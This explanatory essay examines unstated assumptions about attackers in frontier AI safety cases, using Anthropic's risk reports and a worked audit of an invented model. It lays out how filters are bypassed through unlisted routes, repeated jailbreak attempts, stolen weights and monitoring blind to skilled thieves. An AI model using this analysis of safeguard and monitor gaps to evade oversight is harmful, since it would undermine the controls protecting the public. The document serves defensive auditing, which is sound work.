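# Unstated assumptions in AI developers' safety cases when someone is trying to defeat them

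## What a developer's safety case claims and what it leaves out

A safety case is a developer's step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms. More recently, researchers and some developers have begun adapting the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A developer of such a model has to show, for instance, that releasing it will not help someone make a biological weapon. Part of that argument concerns the model itself, and part assumes that nobody has stolen the model, that nobody has found an unguarded way to reach it, and that the staff are honest. Developers do not always write down these assumptions about people, and an attacker has every reason to try to make them false.

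The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, eight years after the Windscale fire, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Instead of checking compliance with rules, regulators set goals, and operators had to argue that they had met them. The reasoning was that operators know their own plant best and that detailed rules fall behind a fast-changing technology. Other British industries adopted safety cases after disasters: offshore oil after the 1988 Piper Alpha explosion, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and most recently high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

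Frontier AI fits this tradition awkwardly. Older safety cases cover a particular system doing a particular job, but Habli and colleagues observe that the new ones start from what a model can do, largely apart from any particular setting, and are concerned in good part with deliberate misuse. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still describes the debate about them as nascent.

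### The parts of the argument

The main claim of a safety case is that the system is safe enough. The developer supports it with further claims, which ultimately rest on evidence such as test results, audit findings and records of use. A branch is one claim and everything that supports it. The argument holds only in its context, which includes who can access the model, how they can access it, and which protections are running.

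Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketched a safety case for a model open to anyone with a free online account. In their sketch, risk becomes unacceptable when the yearly probability of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths reaches one in ten million. The case argues that the risk is below this limit because the model is not capable enough to do such harm. It divides this claim into claims about specific dangerous abilities and supports each with tests. The description of scope lists the case's assumptions, one of which allows for a year of expected progress in prompting and in the software that people build around the model. Once actual progress reaches that amount, the developer must write a new case. Buhl and colleagues require a safety case to state its assumptions clearly, so by their standard an unstated assumption is a defect even if it is true.

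### Documents that now play this role

Most published examples called safety cases are not finished arguments about a real product. In 2025, Habli and colleagues could point to preliminary templates and example cases for particular capabilities, and Buhl and colleagues do not claim that their own sketch would be sufficient or sound. To find out why a developer thinks an actual model is safe, readers have to turn to documents with other names.

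System cards are the most familiar of these. A developer publishes one with each new model, and it consists mainly of test results on the model's abilities and behaviour. Those results are evidence for a safety case, but the card only resembles one, because Buhl and colleagues also ask for an explanation of why the evidence shows that the model is safe enough.

Company risk reports come much closer to a full safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers the company's protections as well as its models and reaches a verdict on each of four kinds of catastrophic risk. It numbers its claims in the section on sabotage by a model. But it covers all the company's models at once, whereas a safety case concerns one system. Its headline verdicts are phrases such as "very low but not negligible", with no numerical limit, and Anthropic redacted some passages for public safety.

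A reviewer can still treat a risk report as an argument. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did so in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. It restated Anthropic's case that the risk in that category was "very low" and concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating.

OpenAI has been slower to adopt the term "safety case". In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, the company commits to documenting why a model's risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may fail. The framework is a policy, so a safety case should be compared with the documentation it promises. In September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star". The guidelines in that paper cover reinforcement learning, the stage in which a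 model learns from scored attempts, but not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express (2026) noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. They mostly concern containing a misbehaving model, and so have less to do with hostile people. By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

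### Inability and safeguard arguments

A pharmacy keeps throat lozenges on an open shelf because nobody can do much harm with them. This is an inability argument. The same pharmacy keeps morphine in a locked cabinet and asks for a prescription. This is a safeguard argument, in which morphine is dangerous but protective measures prevent the harm. It depends on a working lock, genuine prescriptions and an honest pharmacist.

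An inability argument holds that the model could not help cause the harm even with no safeguards. A safeguard argument holds that the model could help cause it, but that the safeguards prevent this. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls the second kind a control argument and expects developers to rely on it more as models grow stronger. OpenAI's policy includes such a shift. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before it deploys a system that reaches "High" capability.

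Anthropic's February 2026 report uses both kinds of argument in its section on known chemical and biological weapons. The company's older and smaller models have only baseline protection (AI Safety Level 2, or ASL-2). Anthropic argues that these models would give attackers little uplift (extra ability to cause harm) "even if fully accessible to them". It bases this partly on a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on the graders' scale, while people who also had Claude Sonnet 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 42%, about 1.7 times as much. Anthropic had set the threshold for stronger protection at 2.8 times. The ratio for Claude Opus 4 was 2.53, also below the threshold, but given the evidence as a whole, Anthropic no longer felt able to rule out the need for stronger protection and moved that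 model to ASL-3. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the report, is also at ASL-3. For the models at this level, the argument relies on filters, vetting of trusted customers and protection against theft.

A sound inability argument still holds if the model is stolen, because the stolen model is too weak to cause serious harm. But the argument still relies on assumptions about adversaries. Clymer and colleagues point out that the testers must be about as good as real users at finding harmful strategies, and that the model must stay incapable as people modify it and build software around it. A safeguard argument requires further assumptions about the safeguards themselves.

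### Four conditions of an assumption

What a reviewer can do about an assumption depends on whether the developer has stated and supported it, stated it without support, ruled it out of scope, or left it unstated. The chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February report contains examples of the first three, and an example of the fourth came to light later.

Anthropic states that its safety argument depends on blocking classifiers working equally well wherever a customer reaches Claude. These classifiers are separate models that read requests and answers and stop those they classify as dangerous. To test whether they work equally well, the company regularly sends identical prompts through Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service and checks that each blocks the same content. A reviewer can examine this test and may think it too narrow.

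Anthropic also assumes that the attackers who matter want the kinds of help its refusal rules cover. It offers no support for this beyond a remark in parentheses that the rules are quite broad. Another assumption is partly supported, so an outsider can at least argue with the reasoning. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of queries over weeks or months, because making a biological weapon is slow and complicated. It admits that it has no confident view on whether a single session could be enough, and explains which protections would still help if it were.

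In an exclusion by scope, the developer openly declines to make the claim for certain cases. Anthropic believes that stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, would be difficult for most attackers, "excluding sophisticated insiders and attackers with nation-state backing". The argument therefore offers no assurance about those two groups.

An unstated assumption is something that must be true for a step of the argument to work but that the developer neither states nor supports. The February report had a serious one, because it compared three customer-facing routes to the models with one another, which could not reveal a fourth route that nobody had listed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that contractors who rate and test Claude's answers reach the models through separate human feedback platforms,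 and that the blocking classifiers had not run on that traffic for eleven months. In a risk report published in August, Anthropic conceded that in February it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It has since raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low, according to The Next Web.

Anthropic redacted one whole entry in its list of ways an attacker might get sustained help, so an assumption missing from the public version may be present in the full one. According to the company's later account, redaction was not why the contractor platforms were missing.

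### How an exclusion drops out of the headline

The sentence about insiders and states appears in a short passage on weight security, but other passages state this limit less clearly or leave it out. A few pages on, Anthropic considers a weapon-maker who steals the weights and judges that this would be "very challenging for the majority of attackers", without naming the two excluded groups. The next entry, on a thief who spreads a safeguard-free copy, refers simply to the difficulty of stealing weights. The overall assessment is that the contribution to catastrophic risk is "very low but not negligible", and the summary table at the front lists "controls to prevent theft of model weights" without mentioning any exception.

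A threat model describes who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what access they start with. The threat model for this section covers individuals or small groups with limited resources, so it is fair to reply that states fall outside it anyway. That reply works for a state that wants to use the model itself. It works less well for a state that steals the weights and then loses or leaks them to others, which Anthropic considers and judges unlikely, partly because it expects to notice and act. It hardly works for insiders, because an employee with the right permissions can be one person of modest means, which is the sort of attacker the threat model describes. The exclusion rules such a person out because of their access, which is a separate condition from their resources.

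"Not negligible" may be meant to cover these cases, but a reader cannot tell. A headline that kept the condition would read "very low, provided that no state-backed attacker or sophisticated insider takes the weights." This is clumsier, but a board or regulator would know which assumption they were relying on.

### Why an attacker changes the argument

Safety engineers developed their methods to deal with accidents. They can estimate how often a valve will stick or a cable will fray from the record of past valves and cables, and that rate does not depend on where the safety case is weak. An attacker looks for the weak points and chooses which failure to cause, so failure rates from ordinary use are a poor guide to what happens under attack.

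Suppose a filter blocks 99.9% of harmful requests. That is the right figure to use in a safety case for people who come across a dangerous topic by chance. But someone who makes a thousand independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.999^1000), and after three thousand attempts the chance is about 95%. Real attackers can also learn from each refusal, and they can repeat or sell any method that works. The developer can detect repeated attempts and close accounts, but then the safety case depends on that detection as well as on the 99.9% figure.

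Developers do try to get evidence of the right kind by paying people to look for jailbreaks. Anthropic offers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's protections across a whole field of harmful questions. Its program has averaged more than 100 active hackers a month since May 2025, and in February it reported that it knew of no universal jailbreak that had become publicly available since then. This is better evidence than a count of incidents among ordinary customers, but Clymer and colleagues warn that users may together put far more effort into finding jailbreaks than the testers did. A hacker who can sell a jailbreak for more than the bounty also has no reason to report it. Anthropic watches for black markets for this reason, and concedes that finding none may only mean it failed to get into them.

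Engineers met a version of this problem when they began connecting industrial equipment to networks. Their approach, called security-informed safety, treats an attack as one more cause of dangerous failure and supports each safety claim with a security claim where one is needed. For example, if a railway argues that its signalling software never lets two trains onto the same stretch of track, it must also show that nobody has altered the software. Clymer and colleagues include a similar step in their method for AI. Before they examine how a model behaves, they want the developer to justify its assumptions about the setting, such as that the weights are secure from human actors and that companies allowed to retrain the model will keep to the terms of service. In control arguments, they also assume that some users will pursue their best available strategy for causing a catastrophe.

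Three groups might try to defeat a developer's safety case: malicious users, insiders and states. Malicious users get access the same way customers do and seek help that the developer means to refuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations in seven areas of harm that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Insiders have access that the developer or a supplier gave them. For example, The Next Web reports that data-labelling contractors obtained a key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. States can act as users, recruit insiders or try to steal the model weights themselves. WDBO (2026) reports that state-sponsored groups were among the misusers Anthropic caught.

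These groups make it harder to rely on four assumptions that are hard to avoid in a safeguard argument: that the weights stay with the developer, that safeguards cover every way of accessing the model, that people use the model roughly as intended, and that insiders can be trusted.

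## How to audit a safety case branch by branch

To find an unstated assumption in a safety case, an auditor has to work out what each step of the argument needs and then check whether the developer has supplied it. Reading the text for errors won't reveal the assumption, because it isn't written down. The audit has seven steps: define the top claim and its scope, draw the system and everyone who has access to it, write the argument as a tree, ask what must be true of people at each step of the argument, record the doubts, trace which claims they undermine, and argue the opposite case.

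Most of the tools come from *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), which proposes a demanding method for writing and testing safety cases for engineered systems in general. Under this method, every step should be as close as possible to a proof, so that anyone who doubts the conclusion must doubt a particular claim, piece of evidence or step between them, and can point to it.

Suppose a developer claims that its new model, M, does not materially raise the chance of a mass-casualty biological attack. M and the figures about it are invented.

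### Fix the top claim and its scope

Nobody can test this claim until the developer defines "materially" and "mass-casualty". The developer tells the auditor that a material increase is more than a tenth above the chance in a world without M, and that a mass-casualty attack kills at least 1,000 people. The claim covers the version of M now on sale, for twelve months. The auditor also asks whose attacks count. The developer says "anyone's", and the auditor writes this down because several later steps hold only for some people.

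*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recommends asking what decision the case supports and which part of the developer's total risk it covers. The case they reviewed did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold before they could continue.

A developer can make a claim easier to defend by weakening it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a claim that a system poses no risk, which few arguments could support with much confidence, with a claim that the risk is below a stated figure. A claim is also easier to defend if it excludes some attackers, as Anthropic does with states and sophisticated insiders.

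### Draw the system and everyone who can touch it

The auditor starts with an engineer's diagram of M, showing servers, software and the flow of requests, and adds the people: paying customers, business customers with their own contracts, contractors who rate M's answers, the cloud company's staff, an outside laboratory that tests M, and the developer's own engineers. The auditor then labels each group with what its members can do. Some can only send requests, while others can send unfiltered requests, copy the weights, or change the filter's settings.

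The drawing should include the people who produce the evidence. An engineer who can edit test results can make a safety case look sound without changing the model. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks on the assurance infrastructure can lead to harm.

Contracts, payrolls and access records are better starting points for this drawing than a list of products. Anthropic's February report compared the routes that customers use, so it left out the company's contractors. An auditor who began with everyone the company paid would have had a fair chance of finding them. The drawing also needs a clear scope. The DeepMind reviewers could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant the laboratory or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Even a careful drawing will leave out access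 that nobody recorded, such as a borrowed key or a forgotten copy.

### Write the argument as a tree

Claims-Argument-Evidence, or CAE, is a notation for drawing a safety case. An argument links each claim to the items below it and explains why they establish the claim. The notation allows five kinds of step. The author can split a claim into parts (decomposition), replace it with one that is easier to check (substitution), make it more precise (concretion), calculate it from other values, or support it directly with evidence.

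In this form, the developer's case for M has three branches:

- Top claim: M does not materially raise the chance of a mass-casualty biological attack.
  - Branch A: M gives little help.
    - Evidence: 40 volunteers with M and 40 with only the internet drafted plans for an attack, and graders scored the two groups about equally.
  - Branch B: safeguards stop those who try.
    - B1: the blocking classifier stops harmful requests. Evidence: it stopped 99% of the requests in a test set.
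    - B2: the account team bans people who keep trying. Evidence: its records show that it closes flagged accounts within a day.
  - Branch C: nobody has M outside the safeguards.
    - C1: no one person can copy the weights. Evidence: the access rules require two employees to approve any copy.
    - C2: nobody has taken them. Evidence: monitoring has raised no alarm.

The drawing doesn't show how the three branches combine. Branch A is an inability argument, so if M gave little help to anyone, the top claim would follow from that branch alone. If branch A fails, the top claim depends on both B and C, so the full condition is A or (B and C).

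None of the 80 volunteers had trained in biology, so the trial supports branch A for untrained people but provides little evidence about anyone else. The safety case is therefore much weaker than it looks with three branches when the user is a trained biologist, the kind of person M might help most. For that user, the top claim depends on both B and C, and an attacker who defeats either one defeats the argument.

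A tree makes it easy to spot a claim with no evidence under it, or evidence that supports no particular claim. It can also look complete when it is not. Most assumptions about people go unnoticed in the steps of the argument, which are drawn as lines between boxes.

### Ask what must be true of people at each step

In most safety cases the lower claims make the upper claim likely but don't guarantee it. Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to close this gap by adding a side claim, or side warrant, that gives the reason the step is valid. In one of their examples, a test process is sound because the means of judging results is sound, the procedure is sound and the testers used the right software. This follows only if nothing else can spoil the test, so the case must include that as a side claim and support it.

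In an AI example, Barrett, Fox and colleagues expand part of a published template for a cyber misuse case, in which a developer claims it could detect a new type of attack and take its model offline within seven days. Three lower claims give the time needed for detection, for revising the safety case and for the shutdown. The times add up to seven days only if each activity starts as soon as the previous one ends, and the side warrant is the claim that it does. Once this claim is written down, a reviewer can ask who might cause a delay. The developer's executives might, since a shutdown is expensive, and so might attackers, who try to avoid detection.

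For each step in M's case, the auditor asks what would have to be true of users, staff, suppliers and thieves for the lower claims to establish the upper one. Branch A holds only if real attackers are about as able and patient as the volunteers and M stays as weak as the version in the trial, which means nobody retrains it or builds better tools around it.

In branch B, the 99% figure is useful only if attackers' requests resemble those in the test set. The account team can ban a persistent attacker only if it can link that person's requests, which may be spread over weeks and several accounts.

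Branch C holds only if the two approving employees do not collude against the company and every copy of the weights is on servers that the two-person rule covers. Even then, the evidence does not fully support the claim that nobody has M outside the safeguards, because C1 and C2 concern only copies of the weights. A contractor whose requests bypass the classifier has M outside the safeguards without copying anything. The missing side warrant is that every request to M passes through the classifier.

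Sometimes neither the auditor nor the developer can put the warrant into words. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a side claim that reads "something missing here" and leaving it unsupported, so that nobody forgets the gap.

### Weigh the evidence against a capable attacker

The lowest steps of the tree need a different question. Evidence that fits a claim may fit its opposite equally well, and then it supports neither. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby describe compares how likely the evidence e would be if the claim c were true with how likely it would be if c were false:

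(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for evidence that could support either side, and negative for evidence against the claim.

In C2, the evidence is that monitoring has raised no alarm. Suppose there is a 98% chance of no alarm if nobody has taken the weights, with false alarms accounting for the other 2%. A clumsy thief would escape notice 10% of the time, which gives a score of 0.81. A skilled thief would escape notice 90% of the time, which lowers the score to 0.04. The same monitoring record is therefore good evidence that no clumsy thief has taken the weights, but almost worthless as evidence against a skilled one.

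Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on these judgements and would be content with "low", "medium" and "high". Those three levels are enough here, provided the auditor makes the judgement separately for each sort of attacker.

### Record the defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt some part of the case. Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method for finding and removing defeaters, called eliminative argumentation. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) proposed the underlying principle that confidence in a safety case should depend on how many defeaters its authors have eliminated.

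The method has three kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. For example, the outside laboratory still has a copy of M's weights, so branch C is wrong. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. For example, the team that trained the classifier also wrote the test set, so 99% is probably too high. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. Even if the classifier does stop 99% of harmful requests, an attacker may still get an answer by asking again.

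Unstated assumptions about people usually appear as undercutting defeaters, which are reasons the conclusion may not follow even if all the evidence is accurate. A review that only checks whether test results are correct will miss them. Authors use the labels for defeaters somewhat differently (Bloomfield and Rushby also use "undercutting" for evidence that is too weak), so it is safer to write down exactly which claim, evidence or inference is in doubt.

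Eliminative argumentation bases confidence on the doubts that people have raised and answered, but it doesn't flag doubts that nobody raised. Barrett, Fox and colleagues also leave open whether answering a doubt should raise confidence above its level before anyone raised the doubt, or only restore it to that level.

#### A checklist for misuse cases

To help reviewers think of more defeaters, Barrett, Fox and colleagues drew up a checklist for inability arguments about cyber misuse. Its questions fall under four headings: fallacious reasoning, uncertainty about the future, completeness, and cognitive biases. One question under the first heading is whether "uplift" has a stricter meaning near the top of the argument than lower down.

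Two questions concern attackers directly. The first is whether the safety case allows for changes in attackers' abilities, including through undisclosed AI tools. The second is whether it covers the range of possible abusers, "including insiders, organized groups, or low-resource users". M's auditor would stop at the second question, because the 80 volunteers resemble only low-resource users and the argument addresses insiders only through the two-person rule.

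An auditor can also check whether the assumptions in separate safety cases are compatible. Suppose M's developer has a second case, on data protection, in which it promises business customers that it deletes their conversations after one day. The account team in B2 needs weeks of records to recognise someone who keeps trying. Each case may look sound to its own reviewers, but together they show that the team cannot recognise such a person on business accounts. An attacker can work this out by reading the company's privacy terms.

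The checklist was written for inability arguments, so it is less useful for safeguard arguments. It has no specific question about stolen weights or routes that bypass a filter. Some of its questions are also too easy to answer. For example, any team can say yes when asked whether it has acknowledged that some risks are unpredictable.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues also recommend a pre-mortem, in which the team imagines that the safety case has already failed and asks for the most likely reason. It is worth repeating the exercise for each group of adversaries on the drawing, asking how that group caused the failure.

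#### A card for each doubt

A reviewer who writes only "the classifier might not work" gives the next reader very little information. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) found several published defeaters that similarly amounted to "Unless it doesn't work". From 46 papers, they drew up 16 criteria for recording a defeater properly and designed a one-page card to meet them. The top of the card has an identifier, type, version, date and status, such as open, mitigated or residual. The six headings below are what, why, who, when, where and how.

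For the contractors who rate M's answers, the "what" would be the step from C1 and C2 to branch C, and the source would be the auditor's interview with the manager of the rating work. Under "why", the auditor would write that the developer had treated copying the weights as the only way to escape the classifier. The "who" entry would give the reviewer's background so that later readers could judge what that person may have overlooked. "When" would be now and each time the company hires a new contracting firm, and "where" would be the rating platform. Under "how", the developer would promise to send the contractors' requests through the classifier and compare the two sets of logs each month. Some rating work needs unfiltered answers, so a smaller group of contractors would remain outside the classifier, and the developer would record this as a residual risk.

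A card can be complete while the problem it describes remains unsolved. In one of Gohar and colleagues' worked examples, a drone's sensors can disagree when something partly blocks the view or when there is clutter on the radar. The proposed remedy keeps the camera from pointing too close to the sun, which does nothing about radar clutter. The card is still marked open and lists failures of several sensors at once among the residual risks. Because all this is on one page, a reader can compare the problem with the remedy in a minute or two.

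### Trace which claims fall

After attaching a defeater to the tree, the auditor checks which claims depend on the part it challenges. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) give simple rules for this in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, and their software applies them. Until someone investigates the doubt, the challenged part and every claim above it, including the top claim, count as unsupported. If the doubt proves mistaken, the claims count as supported again, and the record of the doubt stays in the case for later readers. If it proves correct, the developer must change the argument or the system, or openly accept the flaw as a residual risk small enough to tolerate.

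Under these rules, a claim counts as true if the safety case labels it an assumption and justifies it, even if the case has nothing beneath it as support. A case can therefore pass as complete while it depends on the honesty of two employees, as long as it gives a sensible reason for assuming they are honest. M's auditor should attach a doubt to every assumption about people and keep it there until the developer offers evidence.

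The rules also don't rank doubts, so a trivial one leaves the top claim unsupported just as a fatal one does. To rank the dozens of doubts that a large case will have, the auditor can use two tests from Assumption-Based Planning, a method that James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed for the US Army. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a significant change of plan. It is vulnerable if some plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers.

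In M's trial, for instance, the comparison assumes that the volunteers who had only the internet did not secretly use another AI model. This assumption is load-bearing because such cheating would hide the help M gives, but it is not very vulnerable because the developer supervised the sessions and supplied the computers. The assumption that the two-person rule covers every copy of M is also load-bearing, and it is vulnerable because the outside laboratory needed a copy for its tests.

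Military planners mostly apply the vulnerability test to events such as a budget cut or a change of government. Against an adversary, finding that an assumption is load-bearing is also a reason to rate it as more vulnerable, because attackers look for the assumptions that the argument depends on most. The planners' method also includes signposts, which are early signs that an assumption is failing, and actions that protect the assumption or prepare for its failure. But the load-bearing and vulnerability tests only rank assumptions that someone has already found, and what seems plausible depends on the imagination of the people applying them.

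A failure in one branch can undermine other branches as well as the claims above it. If someone at the outside laboratory leaks M's weights, branch C fails at once. Branch B also fails for whoever has the leaked copy, because the classifier and the account team don't cover that copy. If the new owner is untrained, branch A holds until someone retrains M into a more helpful version. An attacker who finds a way to word requests so that the classifier misses them does less damage. B1 fails, but the account team may still catch the attacker, and the weights have not leaked.

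### Write the assumption register

In the register, a single table, the auditor records each assumption's status in the developer's case, who could break it, how the developer would notice, and which claims would fail if it broke.

| Assumption | Condition in the case | Who could break it | How the developer would notice | Claims that fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Real attackers are about as able as the volunteers | Stated without support | Trained biologists; groups that pool their skills | Repeat the trial with trained people | A, for anyone with more skill than the volunteers |
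| 2. Nobody makes M more capable than the tested version | Out of scope: the case covers M as sold | Anyone with a copy; customers who may retrain M | Test improved versions; unlikely to notice changes to a stolen copy | A |
| 3. Attackers' requests resemble the test set | Stated without support | Malicious users who find new wordings | Pay outsiders to look for gaps; review samples of traffic | B1 |
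| 4. The account team can recognise one person across weeks and accounts | Unstated | Users with several accounts; business customers whose records the developer deletes | Plant test accounts and see whether the team links them | B2 |
| 5. Every request to M passes through the classifier | Unstated | Contractors, staff and partners on other routes | Compare the log of M's answers with the classifier's log | B and C, for people on those routes |
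| 6. Every copy of the weights is under the two-person rule | Unstated | Staff of the outside laboratory or cloud company | Count all copies and have each holder confirm its controls | C; B for whoever gets a copy; A if that person retrains M |
| 7. The two approvers do not work together against the company | Unstated | Two insiders; a state that recruits or threatens them | Have a third person review approvals afterwards | C1, then C |
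| 8. Monitoring would detect a skilled thief | Stated without support | State-backed attackers; insiders who know the monitoring | Hire a team to test the monitoring with a dummy file | C2 |
| 9. The people who produce the evidence report it honestly | Unstated | Insiders on the test and account teams | Have outsiders repeat a sample of the tests | Any claim that uses their results |

Five of the nine assumptions are unstated. Row 2 is an exclusion that the top claim has to reflect. The developer said "anyone's" attack counted but covered only M as sold, not what a thief would do with a copy.

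Rows 2 and 8 have weak entries in the fourth column. A developer whose weights have been stolen will not find out whether the thief's retraining worked. When a developer is unlikely to notice that an assumption has failed, it needs to prevent the failure or make the argument depend less on that assumption.

Small doubts about individual assumptions can add up to a large doubt about the top claim. If the claim needed all nine assumptions and each was 95% likely to hold, the chance that all held would be 63% if they were independent, and could be as low as 55% if they were not. Barrett, Fox and colleagues did a similar calculation for a seven-component fragment of a cyber misuse case. To be 95% confident in the fragment's main claim, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component. They doubt that developers could be that confident in judgements about future events.

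An attacker makes these calculations even less reliable. The 63% figure treats the assumptions as failing independently, but an attacker may break several together. For example, a state that recruits one of the two approvers can also learn from that person how the monitoring works. Safety engineers also have reservations about such figures. In an interview study that Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence and one had a positive view.

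The same team tried to get more repeatable numbers by asking 50 simulated experts, all run on OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini model, how likely various defeaters were. The panel estimated a 73% chance that attackers' own datasets would undermine an evaluation, with a spread of only 4 points over ten runs. The small spread shows that the model gives consistent answers, but it is weak evidence that they are right, particularly about attackers who keep their abilities secret.

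### Build a counter-case

After questioning the steps of the developer's argument, the auditor can build a counter-case, which is a full argument, with claims and evidence, that the top claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend counter-cases as a systematic way to look for defeaters and to resist confirmation bias, the habit of reading evidence as support for what one already believes. The DeepMind reviewers started from the position that the system was unsafe, brainstormed a number of counter-cases, and developed the three most promising.

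An attack tree is a good way to find material for the audit. The security writer Bruce Schneier popularised the technique in 1999. The attacker's goal goes at the top of the tree, and the ways of reaching it go below. The attacker needs only one of the nodes joined by "or", but all of the nodes joined by "and".

An attack tree is close to an upside-down safety case. If the developer needs B1, B2, C1 and C2 all to be true, the attacker needs only one of them to be false, unless another protection covers the gap. An attack tree also shows which failures must occur together. For M, the goal might be that a trained person gets weeks of help. That person could obtain a copy of the weights, use a route without a classifier, or use the public product. To use the public product, the attacker must both get past the classifier and avoid the account team. Business accounts remove the second requirement,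 because the developer deletes the records.

The auditor can then mark which attackers could carry out each option. A malicious user, an insider and a state will often take different paths through the same tree. Because an "or" is only as strong as its weakest option, the auditor can also see where more protection would be wasted. For example, doubling the security around the model weights does nothing to stop an attacker who uses a business account. However, an attack tree can't help with an option nobody has drawn, and a guess at how hard each option is may be badly wrong for a secretive attacker.

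The strongest counter-case against M might make three claims: M gives substantial help to trained biologists, some of them could use it through business accounts without anyone stopping them, and enough would try to raise the yearly chance of an attack by more than a tenth. The trial doesn't settle the first claim. The conflict between the two safety cases gives the auditor good support for the second. The third is the weakest, because very few biologists want to kill people, and the auditor has no figures for how many might.

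This counter-case shows that the developer has no evidence about what M does for trained people and is assuming, without saying so, that few of them have bad intentions. It does not prove that M is dangerous. The assumption may be reasonable, and if so, it belongs in the case with whatever support the developer can find. The developer could also repeat the trial with trained biologists and keep business customers' records for longer.

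Until then, the evidence supports the narrower conclusion that M as sold gives little help to untrained people working alone, and that its safety with trained people depends on three conditions. The filters must cover every route, the account team must be able to follow a persistent user, and nobody outside the developer's control must have the weights.

### Why the list may still be incomplete

An auditor can check that every row of the register is clear and that every defeater has an answer, but no test shows that no rows are missing. Bloomfield and Rushby set a high standard, which requires that authors have dealt with every doubt they identified and that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. The second requirement includes doubts the authors may not have thought of. Bloomfield and colleagues say their 2024 report does not cover how to search for defeaters systematically.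 Gohar and colleagues want formal criteria for completeness but do not offer any.

Two auditors who work separately can roughly estimate how many assumptions they have both missed. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations, and software engineers have used it to estimate undiscovered bugs. If one auditor finds 12 assumptions, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8, or 15. Together they have found 14, which suggests that about one is missing. But the method assumes that the auditors search independently and that every assumption is equally easy to find. If both have the same training and read the same incident reports, their lists overlap more and the estimate comes out too low.

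Auditors also share blind spots with the people who wrote the case. Barrett, Fox and colleagues compare a safety case to a trial, in which the biases of the defence and the prosecution largely cancel out. This works when both sides know the facts and disagree about what they mean, but it helps much less when neither side knows about a witness. An auditor who is eager to find fault but has never heard of the contractors' platform will leave it out, just as the writers did.

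A reviewer's different background helps more than a different motive. The same paper mentions an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' different way of looking at the system. For M, a former fraud investigator may know more about linked accounts than another machine-learning researcher, and someone who manages contractors may know where contractors get their access. The DeepMind reviewers also advise team members to write down their own concerns before discussing them, so that the first person to speak does not set the agenda.

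Language models can add candidates with little effort. *CoDefeater* (2024), an earlier paper that shares four authors with Defeater Cards, tested them on this task. A model is trained on far more text than any one auditor has read, but most of that text is published. It is unlikely to show, for example, that a company gave a laboratory a copy of its weights and never asked for it back.

Gohar and colleagues warn that developers can also abuse the procedure through "defeater hacking", recording many minor doubts, answering them all and leaving out the serious ones. The resulting case looks more thoroughly tested than one that lists three open problems, so a reader who counts answered defeaters will prefer the wrong case. It is better to ask who was allowed to add defeaters and which of their entries the developer removed.

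## The assumption that model weights stay with the developer

Most of a developer's safeguards run on its own computers and act on requests that arrive through its systems. The weights are files, and anyone who copies them can run the model on other computers without those safeguards. A safeguard argument therefore nearly always assumes that the weights stay with the developer, even if its author never states this.

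Two of Anthropic's models show how much can depend on this assumption. The company planned Claude Fable 5 for general release but offers Claude Mythos 5 only by invitation, because of how much Mythos 5 could help with cyberattacks. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's commentary on the company's second risk report, explains that the two models have identical weights and that Fable 5 just has broader blocking classifiers. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5 without any classifiers.

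### What a stolen copy does to the argument

If a thief copies the weights of M, the invented model from the audit, and runs them on rented servers, Branch B fails because neither the classifier nor the account team covers that copy. The classifier's 99% figure is still accurate, but the thief's requests never reach the classifier. The developer also has no log of those requests, so it can't notice or stop an attack in preparation.

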